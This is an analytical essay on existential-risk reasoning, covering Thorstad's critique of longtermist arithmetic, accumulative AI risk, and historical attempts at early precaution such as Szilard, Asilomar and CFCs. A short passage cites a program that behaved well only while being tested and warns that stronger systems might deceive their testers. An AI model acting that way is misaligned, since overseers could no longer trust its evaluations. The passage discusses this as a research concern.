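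All of this assumes that it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. Some people reject that, and think we owe concern only to those who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom estimated that, counting only these people, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion alive in 2003, a harm he put in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", and which problem to work on would depend on where a person could do the most good. He added that if some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a vastly better future, they have far more to lose from extinction. But they also lose by waiting, because they may die of old age first, so people who hold this view would have to weigh speed against safety.

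### Other dangers shorten the future too

David Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts the moral premises for the sake of argument and attacks the arithmetic. He starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of everything after this century's danger is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v(1 − r)/r

This is the same formula as for the health programme, but with centuries instead of years and no end date. The risk that reduces the expected benefits of a near-term fix also reduces the expected value of the future that prevention is meant to protect. That future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

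Now suppose someone halves the risk for this century and leaves later risks unchanged. If the risk was 20 per cent per century, humanity's chance of surviving this one rises by 10 percentage points. Surviving gives humanity five centuries on average, counting this one, so the improvement is worth half a century. If the risk was 2 per cent, the chance of survival rises by only 1 point, but surviving gives humanity 50 centuries on average, so the improvement is still worth half a century. Because the level of risk cancels out, eliminating this century's risk would be worth exactly one century whether the risk was high or low.

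A higher estimate of extinction risk can even weaken the case for prevention. If an effort removes one percentage point of risk, rather than a fixed share of it, the effort is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2 per cent as when it is 20 per cent. Thorstad finds the same pattern when he assumes that later centuries are more valuable. If a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 50,000 present centuries when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but only 4.5 when it is 20 per cent. The claim that we will probably go extinct soon is therefore in tension with the claim that preventing this is astronomically valuable.

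One century is still worth a great deal. If ten billion people live in it, and a life saved counts the same as a life lived, a programme that removed four millionths of this century's risk would match the health programme's 39,100 lives. Removing a trillionth would be worth a hundredth of a life. Thorstad's simple model removes the enormous multiplier that made the comparison look easy, but it doesn't by itself show that the health programme is better. That depends on how much risk people's effort would actually remove.

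A companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), applies this reasoning to published estimates. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk isn't tiny if humanity must achieve it through its own continuing efforts. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the present risk per century at 15 to 20 per cent.

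Bostrom's calculation still holds if people who survive this century will be fairly safe afterwards. In that case, raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred million would be worth roughly a hundred-millionth of all those future lives. The disagreement is about whether the survivors will be that safe.

Thorstad also reworks a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of whether it would be worth spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its present level. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, humanity would survive for a million years with a population of ten billion. On one of their models, each year of human life saved would cost between $18 and $50. Thorstad adds a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all causes, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. He then assumes that the spending reduces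 the risk only in this century, since nobody can be confident of controlling laboratories a thousand years from now. This raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with his rough benchmark of $100 for the best global health charities.

These figures depend heavily on the 20 per cent background risk. If that risk is 1 per cent a century, the final price falls to between $1,800 and $5,000. That is still well above the health benchmark, but many governments would pay it because they value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

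Thorstad's remaining objection is that philosophers often estimate future population by multiplying the number of people a planet could hold by the number of years it will last, but people may not choose to have that many children. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. The objection is fair against anyone who assumes that humanity will always fill the available space. The projection is shaky as a forecast, because nobody knows how many children people will want in the year 2500. Thorstad also says that readers should be uncertain about such long-range projections.

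### The hope of later safety

Longtermists can answer most of this if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" when it can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned restraint. If it survives, it may be safe for a very long time.

*High risk, low reward* also models this. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent for good. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries. If the high risk lasts ten centuries, the figure falls to about 27, and if it lasts 50, to a tenth of one century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before it reaches safety. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily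 on surviving the weekend, but the second is almost sure to die and would do better to enjoy the days that are left.

Thorstad doubts that safety is coming soon. New technology caused the present danger, so more powerful technology might well make it worse. He considers three reasons for hope and finds none strong enough. One is that people may become wiser and more united, but no one has explained how this would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. Another is that settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but these cause very little of the risk on Ord's figures. Settlement would give much less protection against a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease that could travel by spaceship.

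The third reason comes from a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives while survival matters more to them, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear AI and bioterrorism think the danger comes from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Each country would also rather let the others pay for safety.

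Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most to many people who fear AI, that AI itself might end the time of perils. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might be able to control every other danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority. He says that the questions this raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. His objections therefore don't answer pessimists who expect AI to bring both the worst danger and lasting safety. On that view, pessimism about this century is consistent with optimism about all later ones.

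Longtermists don't need to be sure that the risk will fall. If someone gives the most favourable of Thorstad's cases a 1 per cent chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth about 1.7 centuries on average. That is 17 times what it is worth if the risk never falls. The argument from size still holds, but nearly all the value now comes from an outcome with a 1 per cent chance of happening, and people disagree about how much weight to give such unlikely outcomes.

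### The committee needs a city

The objection about cancelling also applies to work on distant dangers. If the Byzantines had founded the Gunpowder Safety Committee in 1400, it would have had to last 545 years before it could do any good against nuclear weapons in 1945. If there were a 1 per cent risk each year that the city would fall and the committee would end, its chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 240. At the same yearly risk, the health programme kept more than three-quarters of its value.

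The programme does well because it helps people from its first year, whereas all of the committee's benefits come in the last. The committee is also easier to destroy, since a lost siege, an empty treasury or an emperor's loss of interest could end it, while only a vast catastrophe would wipe out all the benefits of good public health. The real city fell to cannons after 53 years, and would then have had no use for a committee on superexplosions. Even an engineer who cared only about the twentieth century would therefore have had a reason to help defend the walls.

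Surviving the present danger may not be enough, because later generations also have to keep risk low. Thorstad describes reducing risk over very long periods as a problem of coordination between generations. Each generation has to make sacrifices that mostly benefit later ones, and can't punish its successors for giving up. If the present generation runs a one in ten risk of catastrophe, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

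This reversal has limits. If someone had carried the committee's papers to Venice, the work could have continued there, and engineers in other countries could have had the same idea. A project that many countries share is much harder to lose than one that depends on a single court. The time until the danger arrives matters even more. At the same 1 per cent annual risk of loss, work needed in ten years has a 90 per cent chance of surviving until then. People who expect superintelligence within a decade can reasonably reply that their institutions will probably last that long.

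Near-term disasters may also do more lasting damage than Parfit's comparison suggests. He assumed that the survivors of a terrible war would rebuild, so nearly all of the future would remain. But if birth rates stay low, the population might never make up its losses. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. Wars and famines are also much more common than extinctions, so on these population models, someone who cares about the far future has a strong reason to prevent them.

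### Many small harms and one catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that near-term harms could add up to the catastrophe, rather than being separate from it as this section has assumed so far. Most writers on extinction from AI imagine what she calls a decisive risk, in which a superintelligence suddenly overpowers humanity. She contrasts this with an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up and weaken the systems people rely on, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

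Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has filled the news with convincing fakes, and people no longer know what to believe. Criminals control millions of household devices. Citizens distrust their governments for watching them closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out, and divisions deepened by years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

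The hazard-rate model shows why this would matter. Suppose the yearly risk of collapse stays at 0.1 per cent if people repair the damage, but otherwise rises by 0.1 points a year, reaching 5 per cent in the fiftieth year. Society would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through the 50 years with repairs, compared with 27 per cent without them. These numbers are invented, but if anything like this happens, fixing near-term harms also helps prevent the catastrophe, so there is largely no need to choose between the two.

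Damage of this kind may not accumulate, because societies also repair themselves and learn from their mistakes, which would keep the hazard rate flat or lower it. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local problem can become global. The pandemic does show this, but it is a weak example of irreversible collapse, because economies and supply chains kept working or recovered. Her scenario also depends on a very large shock at the end, an attack that blacks out three continents at once, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society.

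Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, with regulators in each sector sharing what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI, because scattered regulators might be too slow to stop a sudden takeover. But regulators can't tell that a society is close to collapse unless they know roughly where the threshold is, and she leaves that question to later research.

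Kasirzadeh acknowledges that her argument doesn't make every present harm a step towards extinction. Wrongful arrests like Randal Reid's might slowly destroy trust in the courts, or they might remain a serious injustice with no wider effect. Someone who mainly wants to prevent collapse would choose among near-term problems by their wider effects, and might start with the security of power grids. A blackout would kill hospital patients this year, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario it also causes the wider collapse.

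## Can anything useful be done about a danger nobody yet understands?

Even if a catastrophe would be worse than all present harms combined, working to prevent it is a poor choice if the work would make no difference. Dionysus made this objection to the Gunpowder Safety Committee, because its founder couldn't foresee when or how superexplosions would come. If the objection holds for every danger that people don't yet understand, the enormous numbers in the argument from size must all be multiplied by a zero chance of making a difference. But people have tried to prevent dangers they understood badly, and we can check how some of those attempts turned out.

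### Szilard's secret

The real person most like the parable's engineer is Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled the Nazis to England in 1933. He realised that if a neutron could make an atom give off two neutrons, those two could do the same to two more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction would release a huge amount of energy. He patented the idea in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret by warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

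Szilard did not know which atoms would behave like this, or whether any would. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy told the researcher Katja Grace that Szilard's patent assumed a kind of reaction nobody had observed, and that no experiment supported his speculations. Szilard wanted to begin his search with iridium, 15 places away from uranium in the periodic table. Badash (1986) documents that people had been debating atomic energy for some four decades by 1939, so they had plenty of imagination but lacked a reaction that worked.

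The patent achieved nothing. In 1935 Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien, and some suspected that he was after money. He may have been lucky that nobody helped him look for the reaction, because early research into a danger can bring it closer. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he hadn't started the search in Britain, because it might have led Germany to the bomb first.

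Szilard's prospects changed after scientists discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium atoms. By then in New York, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

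Szilard nearly got his agreement anyway. By early April 1939, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Fermi had reluctantly put off publishing, two prominent British physicists had promised support, and a rival laboratory in Washington had agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that a fission bomb was possible but went along. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They disliked secrecy, thought a bomb was many years away, and couldn't believe that everyone would stick to such a pact. A mistaken American news report had also led them to think the main result was already out. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

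Szilard did better in 1940. He held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded other physicists to hold back theirs. One of them had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. In the summer of 1940 another physicist, Gregory Breit, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive results, without any government order.

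This did little harm beyond delaying some papers, though Szilard worried about young physicists who had yet to make their names and suggested paying them compensation. Its benefits are harder to judge. Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions, with the caution that nobody had separately vetted them. She thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, which doesn't seem to have caused the later rush to build a bomb. Wellerstein attributes that rush to a 1941 British report and to Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator whom the British convinced.

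Wellerstein thinks that Szilard's years of solitary speculation did help him in one respect. When he heard about fission, he saw at once that the key question was how many neutrons each split released, and he set up an experiment to find out. But the measures that may have slowed Germany all came after the discovery of fission, when he knew what he was dealing with. Szilard was also trying only to keep the bomb from Hitler, and weapons that could destroy any city in the world were built anyway.

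### Setting fire to the sky

The physicists who built the atomic bomb feared that an explosion might set the whole atmosphere on fire. If it were hot enough, nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release enough heat to make others fuse. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. His colleagues' calculations had largely reassured the group by the first bomb test in 1945, and in 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a fuller analysis with much larger bombs in mind.

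"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would heat the air with the rate at which the hot air would lose energy as radiation. If the air lost energy faster than it gained it, the fire would go out. The losses were greater even under assumptions that favoured ignition. The work took a few physicists' time and was finished six years before the first test of a full hydrogen bomb. The risk was speculative in the sense used here, because they had never seen an atmosphere catch fire, but they knew enough physics to ask a precise question and answer it on paper.

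Such an answer may not be reliable. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) compares the calculation with the one for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not react. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. Nielsen is glad that the physicists got this calculation wrong and not the one about the air.

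Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, writes on the blog that carries *Don't Worry* that the chance of a mistake in a risk analysis can be much larger than the risk it measures. He ran into this problem when he and colleagues analysed whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and the true risk in those cases is one in a hundred. The overall risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the stated figure. If a second team using a different method reaches the same answer, and its errors are independent of the first team's, the risk falls to about one in 90 million. Sandberg recommends this kind of duplication, though he admits it is a hassle.

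His blog post borrows its title from a 1940 *Scientific American* article in which Jean Harrington told readers not to worry about uranium. French physicists had started a chain reaction and watched it die out, because the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms. Harrington reported that most scientists thought other such reactions would probably die out too. The French experiment was sound, but two years later Fermi's team changed the conditions that had made it safe. They used carbon to slow the neutrons down, and the reaction kept going.

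### The biologists' pause

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA associated with a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the result into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after another scientist objected. The following year new methods made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked biologists everywhere to suspend some of these experiments until they had discussed the hazards. As far as anyone knows, they all complied. The discussion took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where the participants agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

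The dangers that scientists feared from recombinant DNA, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer, turned out not to exist. But *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) points out that a scientist can reasonably take precautions against something that probably won't happen, and many who urged caution didn't claim that disaster was likely. They had no reliable way to estimate the chances. They argued from natural selection, imagined scenarios and intuition, often about fields in which they had no training.

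The pause delayed promising research, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thinks worry about engineered germs drew attention away from natural ones, which are still more dangerous as weapons. But the pause also made laboratories safer, which was useful whether or not the original fear was correct. Researchers from other disciplines had been entering the field without knowing how to handle microbes, and their habits shocked experienced colleagues. Now they had to learn. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the meeting also shaped the biosafety levels by which laboratories classify risky work.

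Nobody knows whether the rules would have been enough if the fear had been correct. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions remove half the harm. If a single escape would end civilisation, they delay the end by about a month. The scientists also had reasons to settle for modest rules, since they wanted to resume their experiments and avoid government regulation. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's real legacy is this habit of self-regulation rather than any particular rule.

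The biologists at Asilomar, which people often cite as a model of foresight, were looking only a short way ahead. They were dealing with experiments they could already do, and Baltimore recalls little discussion of dangers more than five years off. The organisers deliberately excluded biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people. In this report's terms, the hazards the meeting considered were speculative but near-term.

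### Ozone and nanomachines

Ozone depletion is probably the best case for early action on a slow danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, which made them safe to handle but also meant they would last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that shields life on Earth from most ultraviolet light. Each chlorine atom could destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reaction leaves it free to react again.

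In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, though nobody had yet observed any such loss. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978 because of the theory and early measurements that supported it. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. The 1974 theory hadn't predicted this hole, which depends on reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC production, and they later agreed to end it. The ozone layer has begun to recover.

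Although Molina and Rowland were wrong about where the damage would first appear and how fast it would come, they were right about which gas to stop making, and the remedy required nothing more. But most governments acted late, so the case is weaker evidence that foresight alone is effective than people sometimes suppose. The early warning still gave scientists 11 years to study the chemistry and gave manufacturers notice to look for substitutes.

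Nanotechnology offers a less satisfying comparison. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that could build copies of themselves, and warned that runaway copies might consume the living world. By 2004 companies were selling products that contained very small particles, and toxicologists feared that these might damage the lungs. That year Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no sign that self-replicating machines were coming in the foreseeable future. They focused on the particles and recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals and keep them out of the environment until more was known. Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in the same year that manufacturing doesn't require free-roaming replicators, so engineers could avoid the accident by not building them, although deliberate misuse would remain possible.

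The advice about particles was useful immediately. Nobody can build a replicator, so the advice about replicators takes no effort to follow and nobody can tell whether it works. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* says that critics accused the nanotechnology ethicists of attending to hypothetical harms at the expense of current ones, a complaint that Nordmann shared. It also repeats the criticism that AI ethicists who consider only the worst outcomes give no guidance for the more likely futures in which the worst doesn't happen but society still changes irreversibly.

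### The warnings people forget

Some alarms did more harm than the danger they warned of. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines on that scale didn't happen, partly because farmers grew much more food. But the book did much to spread a fear of overpopulation, which helped win support for coercive policies. India's government sterilised millions of people, many under pressure, during the state of emergency from 1975 to 1977. In the late 1950s, Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than they did. The United States actually had more, but the fear helped speed up the arms race.

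Cases like these matter because historical examples are not a random sample. Suppose that 1,000 people warn of distant disasters and 10 of them are right. If historians remember all 10, and one in a hundred of those who were wrong, then about half of the remembered warnings will have been right, although only 1 per cent of all the warnings were. Wellerstein wonders whether a visionary is just a crank who later turns out to be correct, and complains that popular accounts of Szilard leave out the confused parts of the patent. Successful prevention also distorts the record, because people may conclude that a danger never existed if it was completely removed.

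The research group AI Impacts tried to search more systematically for people who had acted a decade or more ahead of a severe and complex problem. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers 20 leads. One researcher spent about half an hour on each and scored it for features such as how early people acted, how novel the threat was and how little feedback they got. None scored as high as Szilard, and the group found no clear example of what it was looking for, although it thought six cases deserved more study. The survey can't show how often early action works, because the group found its leads by searching the internet, asking friends and offering a reward, and its heavy weighting of lack of feedback was bound to rank most successful projects low.

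The AI Impacts survey found that even people who seemed to be preparing for a danger without feedback usually had some. The planners of Switzerland's mountain defences, for example, could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common enough for people working on advanced AI to expect some too, or that AI may be unusual in offering so little. The survey doesn't show which is right.

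### What useful early work needs

A handful of famous cases suggest when useful action is possible, though they can't establish a law. The people who accomplished something usually knew the mechanism, at least in outline. They needed few others to cooperate, they could test the danger with few resources, and they chose measures that could be reversed if the alarm proved false.

| | Mechanism | Who had to cooperate | Available test | Reversible? | Result |
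|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Szilard's patent, 1934** | Unknown | British officials | A long search through the elements | Yes | None |
| **Withheld papers, 1940** | Known | American physicists and editors | Counting neutrons | Yes | May have slowed Germany |
| **Burning atmosphere, 1946** | Known in outline | One laboratory | A calculation | Nothing to reverse | Correct reassurance |
| **Asilomar, 1975** | Suspected | Biologists and their funders | Contained experiments | Yes | Safer laboratories |
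| **CFCs, 1974 to 1987** | Known | A modest number of manufacturers, then governments | Measuring the stratosphere | Yes | Ozone recovering |
| **Superexplosions, 1400** | Unknown | Every army with gunpowder | Blowing up barrels | Not during a siege | None likely |

Cooperation becomes much less likely to succeed as the number of people who must take part grows. If each of ten laboratories has a 90 per cent chance of joining a pact, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is only 35 per cent. With 50 laboratories it is about one in 200. Szilard's 1939 agreement failed because one group refused. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless dosing would breed resistant bacteria. He understood the mechanism, but millions of doctors and patients would have had to change their behaviour, and resistance spread. By contrast, only a small part of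 the chemical industry had to change to save the ozone layer.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reaches similar conclusions from a survey of attempts to ban technologies. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private and have strong reasons to. In the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but anyone could copy the code. Sandberg finds that no ban has been completely effective. He also cites the sociologist David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people can most easily steer a technology when it is new, but rarely know at that stage what it will do.

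People who act on speculation are usually wrong, and reversible measures limit the damage. The Asilomar rules became looser as evidence of safety came in, and Breit expected to publish the papers he had withheld, with their original dates so that the authors got the credit. India's government could not promise its victims that the harm done to them would be reversed.

### What could the engineer have done?

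The engineer of 1400 does badly on every count. He knows of no mechanism that could destroy a city. Gunpowder had spread across much of Asia and Europe, and every ruler who could get it wanted it. If he persuaded the Byzantines to give it up while the Ottomans kept it, the Ottomans might conquer them before they could reverse the decision.

He could have run one fairly cheap test by blowing up barrels of powder of different sizes and measuring how far the damage reached. He would have found that doubling the distance takes about eight times as much powder. If one tonne wrecks houses within 50 metres, wrecking them within a kilometre takes 8,000 tonnes, far more than any state of his time could have made. The Gunpowder Safety Committee would then have reported, correctly, that gunpowder would never destroy cities in a single explosion. But anyone who took this as proof that cities were safe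 would have made the same mistake that Harrington made five centuries later.

So Dionysus is right about research into superexplosions. But he also says that the committee could have done nothing useful at all, which would be true only if every useful measure required knowledge of the weapon. In June 1945 Szilard and several colleagues signed the Franck report, which Dynomight's *Maybe there's a pattern here?* quotes at length. They predicted an arms race unless governments put nuclear explosives under effective international control. Bush made much the same argument to President Truman that September. These men understood the weapon, but they failed to secure international control because the great powers didn't trust one another. People can work on reducing that distrust without knowing any physics.

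Something like this has worked on a smaller scale. In 1980 governments agreed on a convention on especially cruel conventional weapons, to which they could add new protocols, and in 1995 they added one banning lasers designed to blind people. Sandberg quotes the Red Cross, which called this the first ban since 1868 on a militarily interesting weapon before anyone had used it in battle. The diplomats of 1980 didn't need to foresee these lasers to leave their successors a procedure for banning them. Asilomar's containment rules didn't depend on foresight either, because a sealed laboratory holds in a dangerous microbe whether or not anyone predicted which one it would be.

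But procedures are not enough when a weapon is very useful. After the First World War, the aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont appealed to the League of Nations to ban aircraft as weapons, without success. Armies wanted planes much more than they wanted blinding lasers. The engineer of 1400 already had a discouraging precedent. In 1139 a council of the Catholic Church had forbidden Christians to use crossbows and bows against one another, but they kept using them. An institution founded in Constantinople would also have had to survive the city's fall and another five centuries, which was unlikely.

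General measures therefore avoid the objection in principle, but they lose most of what was special about the engineer's warning. A treaty body or a habit of inspecting dangerous work has to prove useful against nearer dangers, partly because an institution that does nothing for generations rarely keeps its funding. The practical engineer could have supported either for his own reasons. Fear of superexplosions might justify spending somewhat more on such measures and choosing rules that later generations can extend to weapons nobody has thought of, but it would not help the committee decide what to do immediately.

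### Small versions of large problems

Alexander's answer to the parable relies less on institutions. In the Astral Codex Ten post where he reprinted it, he gives what he considers perhaps the strongest argument for working only on near-term problems, which is that people can't fix a problem until they know what form it takes and have examples to experiment on. He replies that much long-term AI research consists of making such examples. Researchers look for situations where a toy version of a problem they expect in ten years will appear today, and try to solve the toy version. He would rather they practised on systems too weak to resist.

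Alexander's example comes from a list kept by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna. A program learned to recognise when it was being tested, behaved well during the test, and went back to its old behaviour afterwards. In a laboratory, this was a curiosity that made a good paper. Alexander pointed out that it would be much more worrying in a system as intelligent as its testers and in charge of weapons.

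This is a good reply to Dionysus wherever a small version exists, since it replaces a prediction with an experiment. But it is hard to know whether the small version has the same mechanism as the large one. A cannon, for example, doesn't work the way a nuclear weapon does. Even a successful full-scale test can mislead if some detail differs. The Americans had exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, but it ran on liquid deuterium, so the test couldn't have shown them how the lithium in Castle Bravo would behave. Small versions are therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a weak system deceives its testers, they learn that deception can happen, but a stronger system might deceive them even if the weak one doesn't.

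For problems that don't yet appear even in miniature, Alexander suggests looking for easy precautions. Programmers in 1970 could have foreseen that storing a year as two digits would cause trouble when 99 was followed by 00, even though they couldn't have foreseen the computers of 2000. If they had changed the habit then, their successors wouldn't have had to correct so much old code against a deadline. They knew the date and the exact mechanism, which was simple arithmetic, and they didn't need to know much else about the future.

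The example doesn't apply to the engineer, who had nothing comparable to go on. It may also support waiting. Memory was expensive in 1970, and leaving out two digits of the year saved some. AI Impacts, which included the problem in its survey, judged that it remained easy to fix until fairly shortly before 2000. Starting 30 years early was possible and might have been cheaper, but the people who waited still fixed it in time.

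## Is it better to act early or wait until the danger is clearer?

Most people who worry about a new technology don't know when the danger will arrive, so they can't work out how long it is safe to wait. Programmers who put off fixing two-digit years could, because they knew their deadline was 1 January 2000. Without a date, people who start early may spend years on the wrong problem, and people who start late may find that the disaster has already happened or that the technology has spread too widely to change.

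### Collingridge's dilemma

The sociologist Collingridge thought a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows what it will do, and he called this the dilemma of control. In a 1980 passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that by the time people can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge used the car as an example, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today these problems are obvious, but technologies come to depend on one another, so changing an established one means changing many others.

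Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions they could correct cheaply. That means keeping several technical options going, and preferring many small installations to a few enormous ones. If nobody knows what it would cost to fix a mistake, the option with low fixed costs is safer. He criticised nuclear power and the American space shuttle because they took a long time to build and needed a lot of money and specialised equipment.

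Croy objects that flexibility also costs money, and that someone has to decide how much to spend on it. An engineer in 1908 who couldn't foresee air pollution wouldn't have known to pay for monitoring it. If the eventual mistakes are trivial, the money is wasted. But complete ignorance is unusual. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars. Croy therefore recommends developing several alternatives and making sure some are easy to correct, which requires only a rough idea of which mistakes would be serious.

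### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In an example adapted from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a government can clear a forest for farming or keep it. Clearing it now is worth 200. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it contains valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't, with equal chances of each. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140.

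If the government has to decide once and for all, it should clear the forest, because clearing is worth 200 and keeping it is worth 190 on average (320 if the forest is valuable and 60 if it is worthless). But if the government will learn what the forest contains before the later date, it can wait, then keep a valuable forest, worth 320, or clear a worthless one, worth 140. Waiting is then worth 230 on average, which is 30 more than clearing now, so the option value of waiting is 30.

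All of this value comes from the information. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, then waiting would be worth at most 190, and it should clear the forest at once. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. This is often untrue of a new technology, because engineers learn about its faults by building and using it. A country that bans the technology may know little more after ten years, unless other countries keep developing it. Option value is therefore often a better argument for small trials than for a complete ban.

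Option value can be large or small in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary factors such as the forest's value to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the cost of giving up a year's chance to learn more was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

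### Irreversible harm and irreversible remedies

The forest example seems to favour caution about new technology, since development is the irreversible step. But money spent on preventing harm can also be impossible to recover. Pindyck (2001) shows in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* that this is a reason to wait, while the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act early.

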